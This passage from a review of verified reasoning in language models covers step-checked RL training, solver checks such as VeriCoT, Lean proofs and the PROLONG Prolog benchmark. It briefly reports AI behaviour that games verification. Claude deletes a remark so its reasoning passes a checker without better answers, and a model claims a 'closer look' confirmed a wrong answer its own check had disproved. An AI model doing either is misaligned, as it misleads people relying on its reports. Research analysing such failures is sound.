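The usual score is a running average over recent steps that named the same rule, because some rules are harder to apply than others. The answer credit is the GRPO advantage, and steps outside the closure don't get it. Suppose the usual score is 0.6 and half of the sampled answers were right, which makes the credit for a right answer 1. Then s2 receives 3 × (1 − 0.6) + 1 = 2.2. The conclusion about Ben, if it used the same rule, receives 1.2, without the answer credit. Valid steps that the answer doesn't need can still be rewarded, but less than steps that it does need.

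#### Results on ProverQA

Zhang and colleagues trained four models on ProverQA. After training, they scored as follows on its hard problems:

| Base model | Right answers | Valid steps | Steps that fit the named rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 92.6% | 93.6% | 90.2% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 80.2% | 90.8% | 83.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.9% | 58.7% | 19.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.8% | 43.3% | 11.1% |

The base model matters more than the training. Of the four models, only Qwen3 and GLM-Z1 have a built-in reasoning mode. Llama's accuracy is close to the 33% expected from guessing among three options, and most of its steps are still invalid.

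Over all difficulty levels, GLM-Z1 improved most clearly. Its accuracy rose from 71.8% to 89.3%, its share of valid steps from 82.6% to 95.0%, and the share that fit the named rule from 52.5% to 87.3%. Llama's accuracy rose from 46.3% to 54.0%, its share of valid steps from 50.1% to 54.7%, and the share that fit the named rule from 9.2% to 23.0%. Qwen3 reached 96.6% valid steps and 94.4% that fit the named rule.

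Qwen2.5's final accuracy was 62.8%. Its share of valid steps rose only from 67.6% to 70.2%, while the share that fit the rule the model named rose from 18.9% to 41.2%. The model seems to have improved more at labeling its inferences correctly than at making better ones.

These rates are for single steps, and one invalid step breaks a proof. If errors were independent, a model with 70% valid steps would get a whole four-step proof right about 24% of the time. The real figure is probably higher because errors cluster in practice, since a step that relies on a rejected one also fails.

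Zhang and colleagues also removed each part of the method in turn and tested the result on the hard problems. Without the step checks, Qwen3's share of steps that fit their rule fell from 90.2% to 57.7%. Without the closure, it fell only to 85.7%, and its share of valid steps didn't change. Qwen2.5's share of valid steps fell from 58.7% to 40.2% without the checks and to 44.2% without the closure.

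#### A second test of PRoSFI

PROOF-R1 compares its method with its own version of PRoSFI, because Chen and colleagues had not released their code. With Qwen3-8B, PRoSFI came second, with 95.1% of steps valid. With Qwen2.5-7B, the model Chen and colleagues had used, only 62.6% of steps were valid, fewer than before training.

The accuracy figures differ even more. On hard ProverQA problems, PRoSFI scored 93.0% in the original study and 38.6% in the new one. The new test offered "uncertain" as a third option, and the training settings differed, but those changes alone seem unlikely to explain a 54-point gap. PRoSFI's large gains need independent replication before anyone treats them as typical of 7-billion-parameter models.

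#### Transfer to other problems

The models that learned from ProverQA also improved on two datasets they had not trained on. The arrows show the change from before training to after:

| Test set | Base model | Right answers | Valid steps | Steps that fit the named rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | Qwen3-8B | 88.9% → 90.9% | 64.5% → 82.6% | 38.9% → 59.7% |
| FOLIO | Qwen2.5-7B | 49.7% → 62.8% | 69.0% → 69.3% | 15.0% → 28.5% |
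| ProofWriter | Qwen3-8B | 80.9% → 94.9% | 77.1% → 97.6% | 51.8% → 85.5% |
| ProofWriter | Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7% → 67.3% | 66.4% → 73.0% | 15.6% → 31.3% |

The FOLIO test has only 51 problems, with three attempts at each, so Qwen3's gain in accuracy comes from three more right answers out of 153. Its gain in valid steps is more convincing. FOLIO also needs inference rules that the ProverQA training didn't include, such as the one that concludes "someone is a manager" from "Ana is a manager". The researchers listed seven such rules in the prompt and added them to the checker. Among Qwen3's steps that used these rules, the share that were valid rose from 63.2% to 86.2%.

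### When the premises are still in English

In PROOF-R1, if every step in the closure passes, the answer is guaranteed to follow from the premises. Step s1 rests only on premises, so it follows from them. Step s2 rests on premises and s1, so it follows too, and so on up to the answer. But Zhang and colleagues have to assume that the premises don't contradict each other and that the formulas mean the same as the English.

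Neither PROOF-R1 nor PRoSFI tests that last assumption, because both prompts include a formula beside every English premise and answer option. The model doesn't have to invent a relation such as `above`, or decide whether "either … or" allows both to be true. ProverQA can easily supply these formulas because its generator starts from logic and then has a language model write the story. The FOLIO problems also came with formulas, so those results show that the model can handle unfamiliar deductions, but not that it can translate sentences written by people.

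High step validity is therefore weak evidence that the translation is correct. A model could reason without error from the mistranslated two-level rule in the first section and still reach the wrong conclusion about someone's access.

#### Checking during the reasoning

Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning*, trained models to translate their own reasoning into code while solving a problem. The model writes some reasoning in prose, then writes the code, often for a solver such as Z3, and receives the result before continuing. If the result shows that a conclusion is wrong, the model can correct it before building on it.

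An analysis of ordinary prose reasoning motivated this approach. Formal checks disproved 39.3% of the steps in solutions with right answers and 52.4% in solutions with wrong ones. Some of these steps may have been correct, since Cao and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguous text can lead to a wrong translation and so to a wrong verdict.

To create training examples, the researchers had DeepSeek-R1 solve problems in prose and Claude Sonnet 4.5 add code to each part, along with the code's expected output. They then ran the code and kept the examples where the actual output matched. If it differed only slightly, a model rewrote the prose to fit the actual output. They discarded the rest. This produced 14,117 examples for supervised training, which was followed by reinforcement learning on 3,525 harder problems.

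Averaged over six test sets in logic, mathematics and science, Qwen2.5-7B scored:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 30.0% |
| Prose only, supervised | 36.3% |
| Prose only, with reinforcement learning | 37.0% |
| Prose and code, supervised | 49.8% |
| Prose and code, with reinforcement learning | 51.9% |

Both kinds of training used the same problems, so code clearly helped. It is less clear whether checking helped, because the model could also use code to calculate. SimpleTIR, a system that uses code mainly for calculation, averaged 49.4%. It did much better on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems (41.0% against 20.8%), but worse on logic puzzles. The reward also depended only on the final answer, the format and the number of times the model ran code, not on whether the steps were valid.

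The researchers had originally required a verdict of "proved" or "disproved" after every part of the reasoning. This hurt performance in mathematics, because models would use Z3 to confirm a sum when they could have computed it. One problem was to find the smallest perfect cube that is the sum of three consecutive integers. The answer is 27, or 8 + 9 + 10. The model proposed 81, which is not a cube, and wrote a muddled check that returned "disproved". It then wrote that a closer look had confirmed 81.

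Cao and colleagues then made the checks optional, which improved the mathematics scores. An unchecked step can now appear anywhere in a solution, so the method can't guarantee that every step is valid, even though they promise "step-level correctness guarantees" in the paper's conclusion.

#### Checking reasoning already written in prose

VeriCoT, the system that Feng and colleagues built, leaves the model free to reason in prose and translates the finished text. One of their examples asks whether Charlie, who was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, qualifies for a benefit in 2023. VeriCoT processes each sentence of the answer as follows:

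1. A language model translates the sentence into a formula, reusing existing names such as `charlie` where it can and adding new ones where it must.
2. Z3 tests whether the formula contradicts what VeriCoT has already accepted. If so, the step fails.
3. Z3 then tests whether the formula follows from what VeriCoT has accepted. If so, the step passes.
4. If neither is the case, the language model looks for missing premises in the source text or in common sense, and Z3 tests again.

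The claim that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023 doesn't follow from his year of birth alone. VeriCoT adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth, and the step then passes. VeriCoT labels a step ungrounded if it finds no suitable premise, and untranslatable if the sentence can't be expressed in the formal language.

A solution passes only if all its steps do:

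| Test set | Solutions that passed | Right answers among those | Right answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| BioASQ, biomedical questions | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% |
| SARA, US tax law | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% |

On ProofWriter, passing is a good sign that the answer is right. On the other two sets, only about 86 and 56 solutions passed, so the differences of 3 and 7 points could easily be due to chance.

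PROOF-R1's 97.6% on ProofWriter counts single steps, so the contrast with VeriCoT is smaller than it looks. If a solution has five steps and each passes 85% of the time, about 44% of solutions pass. VeriCoT also used a model from 2024, and current models would probably translate better. But the pass rate is much lower on medical abstracts and statutes than on generated sentences, which suggests that the language is a large part of the difficulty.

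Almost every pass also depended on premises that the language model had added. When it could not add any, the pass rates were 3.3%, 2.9% and 0.6%. Another language model judged that 87% to 96% of the added premises attributed to the source text came from it, and that 84% to 93% of the common-sense ones were acceptable. On BioASQ, it found that about one in eight supposedly sourced premises had no support in the source. An argument that rests on one of these can still pass, since Z3 tests only whether the conclusion follows from the premises. Feng and colleagues say that VeriCoT cannot guarantee that either the prose or the premises are correct.

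The translation can also cause a solution to fail for reasons that have little to do with its argument. One ProofWriter solution reached the right answer by a valid route but failed because it included an aside, unsupported by the text, that no other animals ate each other. Other failures came from real errors. One BioASQ solution gave 1,000 daltons (a unit of molecular mass) as the limit for molecules passing through a channel in cell membranes, then concluded that the channel could carry much larger drug molecules.

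Feng and colleagues used VeriCoT's checks to choose training examples for Qwen2.5-7B. On ProofWriter, training on solutions that passed the checks raised accuracy from 47.5% to 51.1%, while training on randomly chosen solutions gave 47.3%. Training the model to prefer passing solutions over failing ones brought accuracy to 51.8% and raised the pass rate from 21.8% to 27.8%. These are small gains on a test of 400 problems.

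Claude was also given the reasons for each failure and asked to revise its reasoning. The pass rate rose to 60.1% on ProofWriter, 33.4% on BioASQ and 25.2% on SARA, but accuracy changed by less than two percentage points on each. Much of the revision seems to have made the text easier to verify without improving the answers. In one tax case, VeriCoT could not translate the remark that "there might be jurisdictional implications" because it expresses only a possibility. The solution passed after Claude deleted the remark.

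## How well do models write typed proofs?

In mathematics, the best models can now write typed proofs of theorems that had been open for generations. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and several independent checkers accept it. There is much less evidence that models can do the same with everyday text, which has no shared library of definitions and no agreed formal statement to prove. One attempt to type-check a model's ordinary chain of thought had a reported gain of 50 percentage points, but most of it probably comes from a weak baseline.

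### Proofs as programs

Programming languages sort values into types. The value 5 is a number, "Ana" is a piece of text, and a function that measures the length of a text has the type text → number. Before the program runs, a type checker confirms that every function receives input of the right type, so it would reject an attempt to measure the length of 5.

The Curry–Howard correspondence extends this idea to logic. A proposition is a type, and a proof of the proposition is a program of that type. Take the proposition "if Ben supervises Cai, then Ben is above Cai". Its proof is a function that takes any proof that Ben supervises Cai and returns a proof that Ben is above Cai. Perrier (2025), in *Typed Chain-of-Thought*, lists the counterparts of the other logical connectives, which amount to the following:

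| Proposition | What a proof of it contains |
|---|---|
| A and B | A proof of A and a proof of B |
| A or B | A proof of one of them, labelled to show which |
| If A then B | A function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B |
| For every x, P(x) | A function that takes any x and returns a proof of P(x) |
| There is an x such that P(x) | A particular x and a proof of P(x) for it |

Checking a proof then means checking the type of a program. This is a complete proof in Lean that Ana may read Cai's file:

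```
theorem ana_may_read_cai
    {Person : Type} {ana ben cai : Person}
    {supervises above may_read : Person → Person → Prop}
    (h1 : supervises ana ben)
    (h2 : supervises ben cai)
    (h3 : ∀ x y, supervises x y → above x y)
    (h4 : ∀ x y z, supervises x y → above y z → above x z)
    (h5 : ∀ x y, above x y → may_read x y) :
    may_read ana cai :=
  h5 ana cai (h4 ana ben cai h1 (h3 ben cai h2))
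```

Everything before `:=` is the statement. The lines in curly braces introduce the people and the relations, `h1` to `h5` are the premises, and `may_read ana cai` is the conclusion. `Prop` is Lean's name for propositions. The last line is the proof, and it reads from the inside out:

1. `h3 ben cai` is a function that expects a proof that Ben supervises Cai. It receives `h2`, which is one, and returns a proof that Ben is above Cai.
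2. `h4 ana ben cai` expects a proof that Ana supervises Ben and a proof that Ben is above Cai. It receives `h1` and the result of step 1, and returns a proof that Ana is above Cai.
3. `h5 ana cai` turns this into a proof that Ana may read Cai's file, which is the type that the theorem requires.

If a model wrote `h1` instead of `h2`, Lean would report a type error, because `h1` is about Ana and Ben, while `h3 ben cai` requires a proof about Ben and Cai. An invalid step is therefore the same kind of mistake as passing a number to a function that takes text.

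### What the kernel guarantees

People and models rarely write the proof program by hand. They usually write tactics, which are commands such as `simp` that Lean uses to construct the program. Lean's kernel, a small separate piece of code, then checks the program's type. A bug in a tactic can't by itself make Lean accept a false theorem, because the kernel would reject the faulty program.

In the example, the kernel guarantees that the conclusion follows from `h1` to `h5`. It can't check whether Ana really supervises Ben or whether `h5` matches the organisation's policy. If the premises contradicted each other, it would accept any conclusion, as the solvers in the previous section would.

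A Lean file can also compile without proving its theorem. The word `sorry` closes any goal without a proof, so that authors can leave gaps while they work. An author could also declare the conclusion as an axiom. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* therefore includes checks that the build compiles the file containing the main theorem and that the proof uses only Lean's standard axioms.

The kernel has had bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. It contained no `sorry`, and the kernel accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (Leonardo de Moura, 2026) traces this to a missing check in the kernel's code, not to a flaw in Lean's logic. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the report. More worryingly, a week-old version of nanoda, an independently written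 kernel, also accepted the proof because of an unrelated bug.

Lean now comes with several extra kernels. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and proved it consistent, under heavy human supervision. As de Moura explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), everything that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so it can't accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one. A compiler fault could still make it give a wrong result, so Lean's developers also provide a version in another language, Rust.

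### How models learn to write Lean

Training usually has two stages, which Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers*. The model first learns to imitate proofs that Lean has accepted. It then goes through reinforcement learning, where a proof typically gets a reward of 1 if Lean accepts it and 0 if not, so an invalid argument gets no reward even if its conclusion is true.

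Google DeepMind's AlphaProof trained on about 80 million formal statements, according to *AI, 수학 '100년 난제' 해법 제시* (2025) in the Korean newspaper Dong-A Ilbo. For a hard problem, it also generated millions of similar ones and trained on them. It solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry, solved a fourth. Their combined score was at silver-medal level. In July 2025 Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, reached gold-medal level using Lean, according to the timeline on Lean's website.

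However, the reward's reliability depends on the statement being proved. Suppose a problem asks for all real numbers *x* with *x*² = 4, and the model may fill in the answer before proving it. The model can answer "the set of all *x* with *x*² = 4", and Lean will accept the proof even though the model hasn't solved the equation. Lin and colleagues prevent this by letting their models propose new answers only when the answers are whole numbers or decimals.

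The provers are small, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Each receives a statement with a blank for the answer, plus several candidate answers from another model, and tries to prove at least one. On 630 competition problems, with a very small model supplying the candidates, the 1.7-billion-parameter prover proved the right answer for 40.5%. The usual method, which tries each candidate separately, did so for 34.6% with the same number of attempts. Majority voting alone got 52.9% of the answers right. Using a vote only where the system found no proof raised this to 59.8%, but many of those right answers had no proof.

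Developers of small provers often report scores on miniF2F, which has 244 test problems from school competitions, and PutnamBench, which has 672 from a university competition. Several of the original formal statements in miniF2F were wrong, so *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) uses a revised set and adds altered versions of all 244 problems. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) adds graduate-level physics problems. These tests are too small and too easy to measure the strongest models, which now work on whole theories.

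### Where models stand in late 2026

Translating a known proof into a formal language used to take years. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, puts the human effort behind one such project, the Kepler conjecture on stacking spheres, at about 20 work-years. It produced roughly 500,000 lines. AI systems have since done much larger jobs:

| 2026 | Work | Size in Lean |
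|---|---|---|
| March | Sphere packing in 24 dimensions (Math Inc.) | 500,000 lines, later cut to 200,000 |
| September | Fermat's Last Theorem (Anthropic) | 13 million lines, written in 11 days |
| November | The Stacks Project, a 7,654-page reference work on algebraic geometry (Axiom) | About 16 million lines |
| November | The Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge, with Claude) | 17 million lines |

The figures for the Stacks Project come from Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*. Of the four, only the Riemann proof established a previously unpublished result.

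Checking the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis took about a day. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles, that the theorem it proves is exactly that statement, and that the proof is valid. Dozens of people compiled the code, two separate tools compared the theorem with the statement, and several kernels, including con-leche, accepted the proof.

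Nobody can yet explain why the proof works, which shows that a typed proof can be completely checkable and still almost useless as an explanation. In *Riemann puzzle*, Business Standard quotes Alpöge as writing that "the Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles". In *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, ENTER.CO quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who considers the proof very likely correct but says that no human understands it.

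These projects show what models can do, but not how often they fail. People also chose the problems, and Alpöge says that he guided Claude towards the right approach. Still, writing typed proofs is no longer confined to AI companies. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician who subscribes to a leading model can use to verify their own papers. Small general-purpose models are far behind the leading ones, as Chen and colleagues' failed attempt with Lean showed.

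Models can also write proofs about software. A presentation from Lean (2026) describes a general-purpose AI converting zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean. The AI then proved that compressing and then decompressing any data returns the original, as long as the data fit within the chosen size limit.

### Why everyday text is harder

Alpöge could take the statement of the Riemann hypothesis from Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts had already vetted it. Hales counts nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions in Mathlib, and a proof can cite any of them. When AlphaProof needed a result that Mathlib lacked, it had to prove that result from scratch.

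Mathematicians also have trouble when the library lacks the definitions they need. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the blog Xena, reports that one formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, without a proof, relies on over 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. Axiom's statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those lines carefully.

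Even a two-line statement can be wrong. In one version of Fermat's Last Theorem on the blog, *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

People would notice that mistake quickly, because nobody could prove the theorem. According to the blog, the existence of Axiom's proof is by far the best evidence that the classification of finite simple groups is stated correctly. This makes sense for a deep theorem, since a careless change would probably make it false. But a proof is weak evidence that an everyday problem was translated correctly, because a mistranslation can easily make the statement easier to prove.

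In an example from Lin and colleagues, some children share 12 candies and get four each, so there are three children. A model translated the question as asking only for a number that divides 12, leaving out the four candies per child. Lean then accepted a proof that the answer is 3 and another that the answer is 6. Both proofs are valid, because both numbers divide 12.

The researchers turned this into a test. If a problem has only one answer and Lean accepts proofs of two, the formal statement must be wrong. The test caught 1.8% of the statements that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote, and at least 6.1% of those from weaker translators. The true error rates are higher by an unknown amount, because the test misses a wrong statement if the prover can prove only one answer for it. These were also mathematics problems, most of which have a single answer. The test doesn't work for a question about who may read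 whose file if several people may. Such questions also use terms that no library defines, such as what counts as supervising someone.

Code and text can also differ in research mathematics. According to Xena, about 38 of the 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026 came with code that didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI hadn't claimed that the code did. A Cambridge team led by Anders Hansen found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, doesn't match the accompanying paper. The Hindustan Times, in *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, reports that Hansen still expects the Lean code to contain a real solution. The kernel checks only the code, so passing it doesn't show that the paper's argument is correct.

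### Typing the chain of thought

Perrier tried to get some of the benefit of types without asking the model for Lean. In this approach, called Proof-Carrying Chain-of-Thought, GPT-5 solves school arithmetic problems using a short list of permitted rules, each with a type. They include:

```
Extract-Number : String → ℚ
Compute-Add    : ℚ × ℚ → ℚ
Compute-Mul    : ℚ × ℚ → ℚ
Therefore      : ℚ → Answer
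```

`String` means text, and ℚ means the rational numbers (whole numbers and fractions). `Compute-Add`, for example, takes two numbers and returns one. Numbers have units, such as `count` or `usd` for dollars. The model can add two numbers only if they have the same unit, and multiplying by a dollar amount gives a dollar amount.

One problem describes a raspberry bush with six clusters of 20 fruit and 67 single fruit, and asks for the total. GPT-5 writes a program with premises, operations and an answer:

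| Label | Content | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| v1 | 6 | count |
| v2 | 20 | count |
| v3 | 67 | count |
| t1 | v1 × v2 = 120 | count |
| t2 | t1 + v3 = 187 | count |
| Therefore | 187 | count |

Software turns the program into a typed reasoning graph. The graph has one kind of node for values and another for operations, with arrows from each operation's inputs to the operation and from there to its output. The software then calculates several measures:

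- **Coverage** is the share of steps that fit into the graph, here 2 out of 2.
- **Evidence validity** is the share of steps whose rule received the right kind of input, also 2 out of 2.
- **Unit validity** is the share of calculations with compatible units, again 2 out of 2.
- **Path existence** records whether arrows lead from the premises to the answer. Here they do, through t1 and t2.

A program passes the relaxed gate if its evidence validity is at least 0.30 and a path exists. The strict gate requires a path, consistent numbers, and scores of at least 0.80 for both evidence validity and unit validity. The results use these thresholds, although the paper elsewhere gives 0.50 for coverage and 0.60 for evidence validity.

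GPT-5 writes three programs per question. The system returns the most common answer among those that pass, and no answer if none does.

Checking units can catch a mislabeled number even when the answer is right, as another of Perrier's examples shows. Joseph spent $500 in May and $60 less in June, and the task is to find the total. The program labels the 60 as a count instead of dollars, so subtracting it from $500 breaks the unit rule. Unit validity falls to 0.5, and the strict gate rejects the program even though its answer, $940, is correct. The relaxed gate accepts it.

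#### How much do the type checks help?

Perrier tested the method on 199 questions from GSM8K:

| Gate | Accepted programs right | Rejected programs right | Questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | 87.2% | 40.9% | 69.8% |
| Strict | 91.6% | 42.4% | 54.3% |

The baseline got 19.6% of the questions right, 50 points less than the relaxed gate, but it made GPT-5 answer without showing any working. Most of the difference could therefore come from letting the model work in steps, which would help with or without types.

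A fairer baseline is the accuracy of the same programs before any filtering. Of the 586 accepted programs, 511 were right, as were 251 of the 614 rejected ones, for a total of 762 out of 1,200, or 63.5%. The relaxed gate and the vote add about six points, rather than 50, over picking a program at random.

In Perrier's own test without the gate, a vote among all the programs was right on only 35.7% of the questions. This result and the 63.5% figure can't both be right if each question had three programs. When a vote among three is wrong, at most one of the programs can have been right. If the vote failed on 64.3% of the questions, the programs' average accuracy could be at most 35.7% + 64.3%/3, or about 57%, which is below 63.5%.

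The number of programs is also wrong. Three programs for each of 199 questions would make 597, about half of the 1,200 in the results, and the appendix doesn't explain the rest. Only 140 questions had a program that passed the relaxed gate, so at most 420 programs could have been accepted, but the paper reports 586. The program and question figures probably come from different sets of runs, so even the six-point estimate is rough.

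The gate may work better as a way to decide when to answer. The system answered only 140 questions, and its overall accuracy of 69.8% means it got 139 right. If these figures are correct, it was almost always right when it answered. But 59 is a lot of school arithmetic problems to decline. The 3-billion-parameter model that Mellgren and colleagues trained to write Prolog got 85.3% of its GSM8K problems right with a single program each.

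The gap between accepted and rejected programs may have causes other than the type checks finding errors. Harder questions may produce both more incomplete programs and more wrong answers. Perrier also mentions that GPT-5's output was often cut off and had to be requested again with a higher limit. Any program that remained incomplete would probably have been rejected and lacked a right answer, regardless of its types. Comparing accepted and rejected programs for the same question would help separate these explanations.

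#### What does a certificate certify?

These types are far weaker than Lean's. In Lean, the type of a proof is the whole proposition, so no program has the type "6 × 20 = 130". In Perrier's system, the type of a multiplication specifies only that it takes two numbers and returns one, so a step that gives 130 for 6 × 20 still type-checks. The strict gate therefore needs a separate consistency check.

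Checking units doesn't catch every wrong program. Suppose GPT-5 wrongly added the 6 clusters to the 67 single fruit and multiplied the sum by 20, for a total of 1,460 raspberries. The program would pass both gates, because all three numbers are counts, every operation is well typed, the arithmetic is right, and a path leads to the answer. The system would also reject some correct programs, because it forbids dividing by dollars. For example, it wouldn't allow dividing $20 by $4 to find how many $4 sandwiches someone can buy.

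Perrier goes further and describes a well-typed program as a certificate of "computational faithfulness", meaning that the written reasoning reflects the computation behind the answer. As evidence, Perrier compares the programs with GPT-5's prose reasoning. Every operation in the program matched a line of the prose in 43% of cases, at least half matched in another 38%, and fewer than half matched in the remaining 19%.

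This shows that two texts from the same model often agree. Both could still be explanations of an answer that GPT-5 reached in some other way, and the type checker can't detect this because it checks only the text. Perrier concedes that the traces in the experiments don't necessarily cause the model's answers. To find out whether they do, researchers would have to change a step in the reasoning, or the activity inside the model, and see whether the answer changes as the program predicts.

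## How far can a model carry out the deduction without an interpreter?

A current reasoning model can usually work out the right answer to a small logic program by itself. Its accuracy falls steeply on larger programs, even though each step is just as simple. In the most thorough test, most models did little better than guessing on programs with more than about 100 rules. SWI-Prolog solved programs with over 2,000 rules in less than half a second.

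That test is PROLONG, the benchmark that Al-Negheimish and colleagues built. The problems are already in Prolog, so the models had nothing to translate.

### What a PROLONG problem looks like

Here is a small program of the same kind, though PROLONG uses meaningless names such as `p` and `o1`:

```
may_enter(X,Y) :- cleared(Y,X), trained(X).
cleared(X,Y) :- open(X), vetted(Y).
vetted(X) :- checked(X).
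trained(ana).
open(lab).
checked(ana).
trained(ben).
open(store).
checked(cai).
```

Ana may enter the lab, because every condition leads back to a fact. Ben may not enter the store, because nothing shows that anyone checked him. The depth of a query is the number of rules on the longest path from the query to a fact, which is three here. A model also has to notice details such as the swapped arguments in the first rule.

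The researchers' software generates each program as follows:

1. It starts from a query that should succeed and writes a rule for it, usually with about two conditions.
2. It writes a rule for each condition in turn. One branch continues to the full depth, while the others stop at random points. Where a branch stops, the condition becomes a fact.
3. It copies all the facts with new constants, then changes one constant in one copied fact. A second query, about the new constants, now fails for lack of that fact.
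4. It shuffles the rules and facts.

There are 100 programs at each even depth from 0 to 22, with two queries each, or 2,400 in all. Half the queries are provable, so guessing would score 50%. Each relation has only one rule, and the programs contain no recursion or negation, so a model never has to choose between rules or backtrack.

Al-Negheimish and colleagues describe the proofs as simple chains for this reason. But the proofs branch, so a depth of 22 means far more than 22 steps. These are the median sizes, with SWI-Prolog's time for a provable query:

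| Depth | Rules | Facts | Tokens | Goals in the proof | SWI-Prolog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 26 | 351 | 21 | 0.03 s |
| 10 | 95 | 268 | 2,543 | 229 | 0.05 s |
| 16 | 666 | 1,788 | 17,059 | 1,557 | 0.13 s |
| 22 | 2,425 | 6,381 | 62,071 | 5,604 | 0.42 s |

### Where the models fail

The eight models were GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and three Qwen models, all released between February and April 2026. All did well on shallow programs, and most approached chance beyond depth 10. Claude's accuracy was close to GPT-5.5's until depth 12, then dropped sharply between depths 14 and 16. GPT-5.5 remained accurate until about depth 16 and scored 67% at depth 20.

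Every program fitted easily within the models' context windows, the amount of text they can process at once. Output was limited more tightly, to 64,000 tokens for most models and 82,000 for the Qwen models. At depth 22, a limit of 64,000 tokens allows only about 11 tokens for each goal in the proof. Al-Negheimish and colleagues acknowledge that a higher limit might improve accuracy.

The token limit doesn't explain most of the failures. Two of the Qwen models often ran out of tokens, but GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude and DeepSeek averaged fewer than 20,000 at every depth. At depth 22 that is less than four tokens per goal, and even a short fact takes more than that, so these models almost certainly didn't write out whole proofs.

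Skipping steps is risky because models can do only a little deduction without writing out the steps. In one *ImplicitHop* (2026) test, three models had to link facts from the prompt with their reasoning mode off. All three were at least 94% accurate on chains of up to three facts, but with six facts, one scored 29% and the other two fell to chance. The limit is rising. *Think Fast* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 exceeded 50% on chains of five and six steps without written reasoning, though a PROLONG proof can have thousands of steps.

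Models that write out their steps can be very accurate on simpler problems. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) tested whether models could work out which items are equivalent from a list of equivalent pairs. DeepSeek-R1's error rate roughly doubled with each extra step, from about 0.04% at depth 3 to just under 1% at depth 7.

### Is it the depth or the length?

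Deeper programs are also longer, so the main results can't show whether depth or length causes the errors. To separate the two, Al-Negheimish and colleagues generated 50 programs of depth 10 and asked about goals at different depths within each one. In the example above, they could ask whether Ana may enter the lab (depth 3), whether someone vetted her (depth 1) or whether someone checked her (depth 0), all with the same program in the prompt.

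DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the three Qwen models took this test. The table shows their average accuracy:

| Depth of query | Original programs | Tokens | Shared programs | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1% | 133 | 85.5% | 2,604 |
| 2 | 99.1% | 197 | 83.3% | 2,604 |
| 4 | 97.8% | 351 | 77.3% | 2,604 |
| 6 | 89.5% | 690 | 76.5% | 2,604 |
| 8 | 84.3% | 1,329 | 74.7% | 2,604 |
| 10 | 69.8% | 2,543 | 68.3% | 2,604 |

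Depth and program length both affect accuracy. Accuracy fell by 17 points between depth 0 and depth 10 when length was fixed, and it was lower in the longer program when depth was fixed. In a statistical model of the results, the two effects were similar in size.

The result at depth 0 is the most surprising. The model only has to find one fact in a program of about 2,600 tokens, with no deduction, yet one answer in seven was wrong. That error rate is an average across models, including one with only 4 billion parameters, so the strongest models may do much better. Deeper queries need more facts as well as a longer chain of rules, and this experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

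### The drift towards "unprovable"

As the programs grew, most models became more likely to answer that a query was unprovable, whether or not it was. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected 97 of the 100 provable queries and 91 of the 100 unprovable ones. A test containing only unprovable queries would have made it look reliable, with 91% accuracy. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found a similar problem outside Prolog, where most models leaned towards a fixed "yes" or "no" and their overall accuracy concealed it.

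Al-Negheimish and colleagues suggest that the models are effectively giving up. They also see signs of overlooked facts in the traces. When GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected a query, its proof typically started correctly, then treated a necessary fact as missing even though it was in the program.

Even a small, constant rate of such oversights would cause more errors on provable queries as depth increases. If a model overlooked one needed fact in every 1,000, it would find all the facts 87% of the time at depth 10, where a query needs about 134, but only 4% of the time at depth 22, where it needs about 3,190. On an unprovable query, the model would still answer correctly after such an oversight, but its reasoning would be wrong.

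#### What the traces gave as the reason

The researchers checked whether GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek had found the fact that was really missing. GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 84 of the 100 unprovable queries at depth 22, with these explanations:

| Explanation | Cases |
|---|---|
| Named the missing fact | 34 |
| Blamed something that was provable | 21 |
| Gave a vague or incomplete proof | 15 |
| Gave only the answer | 14 |

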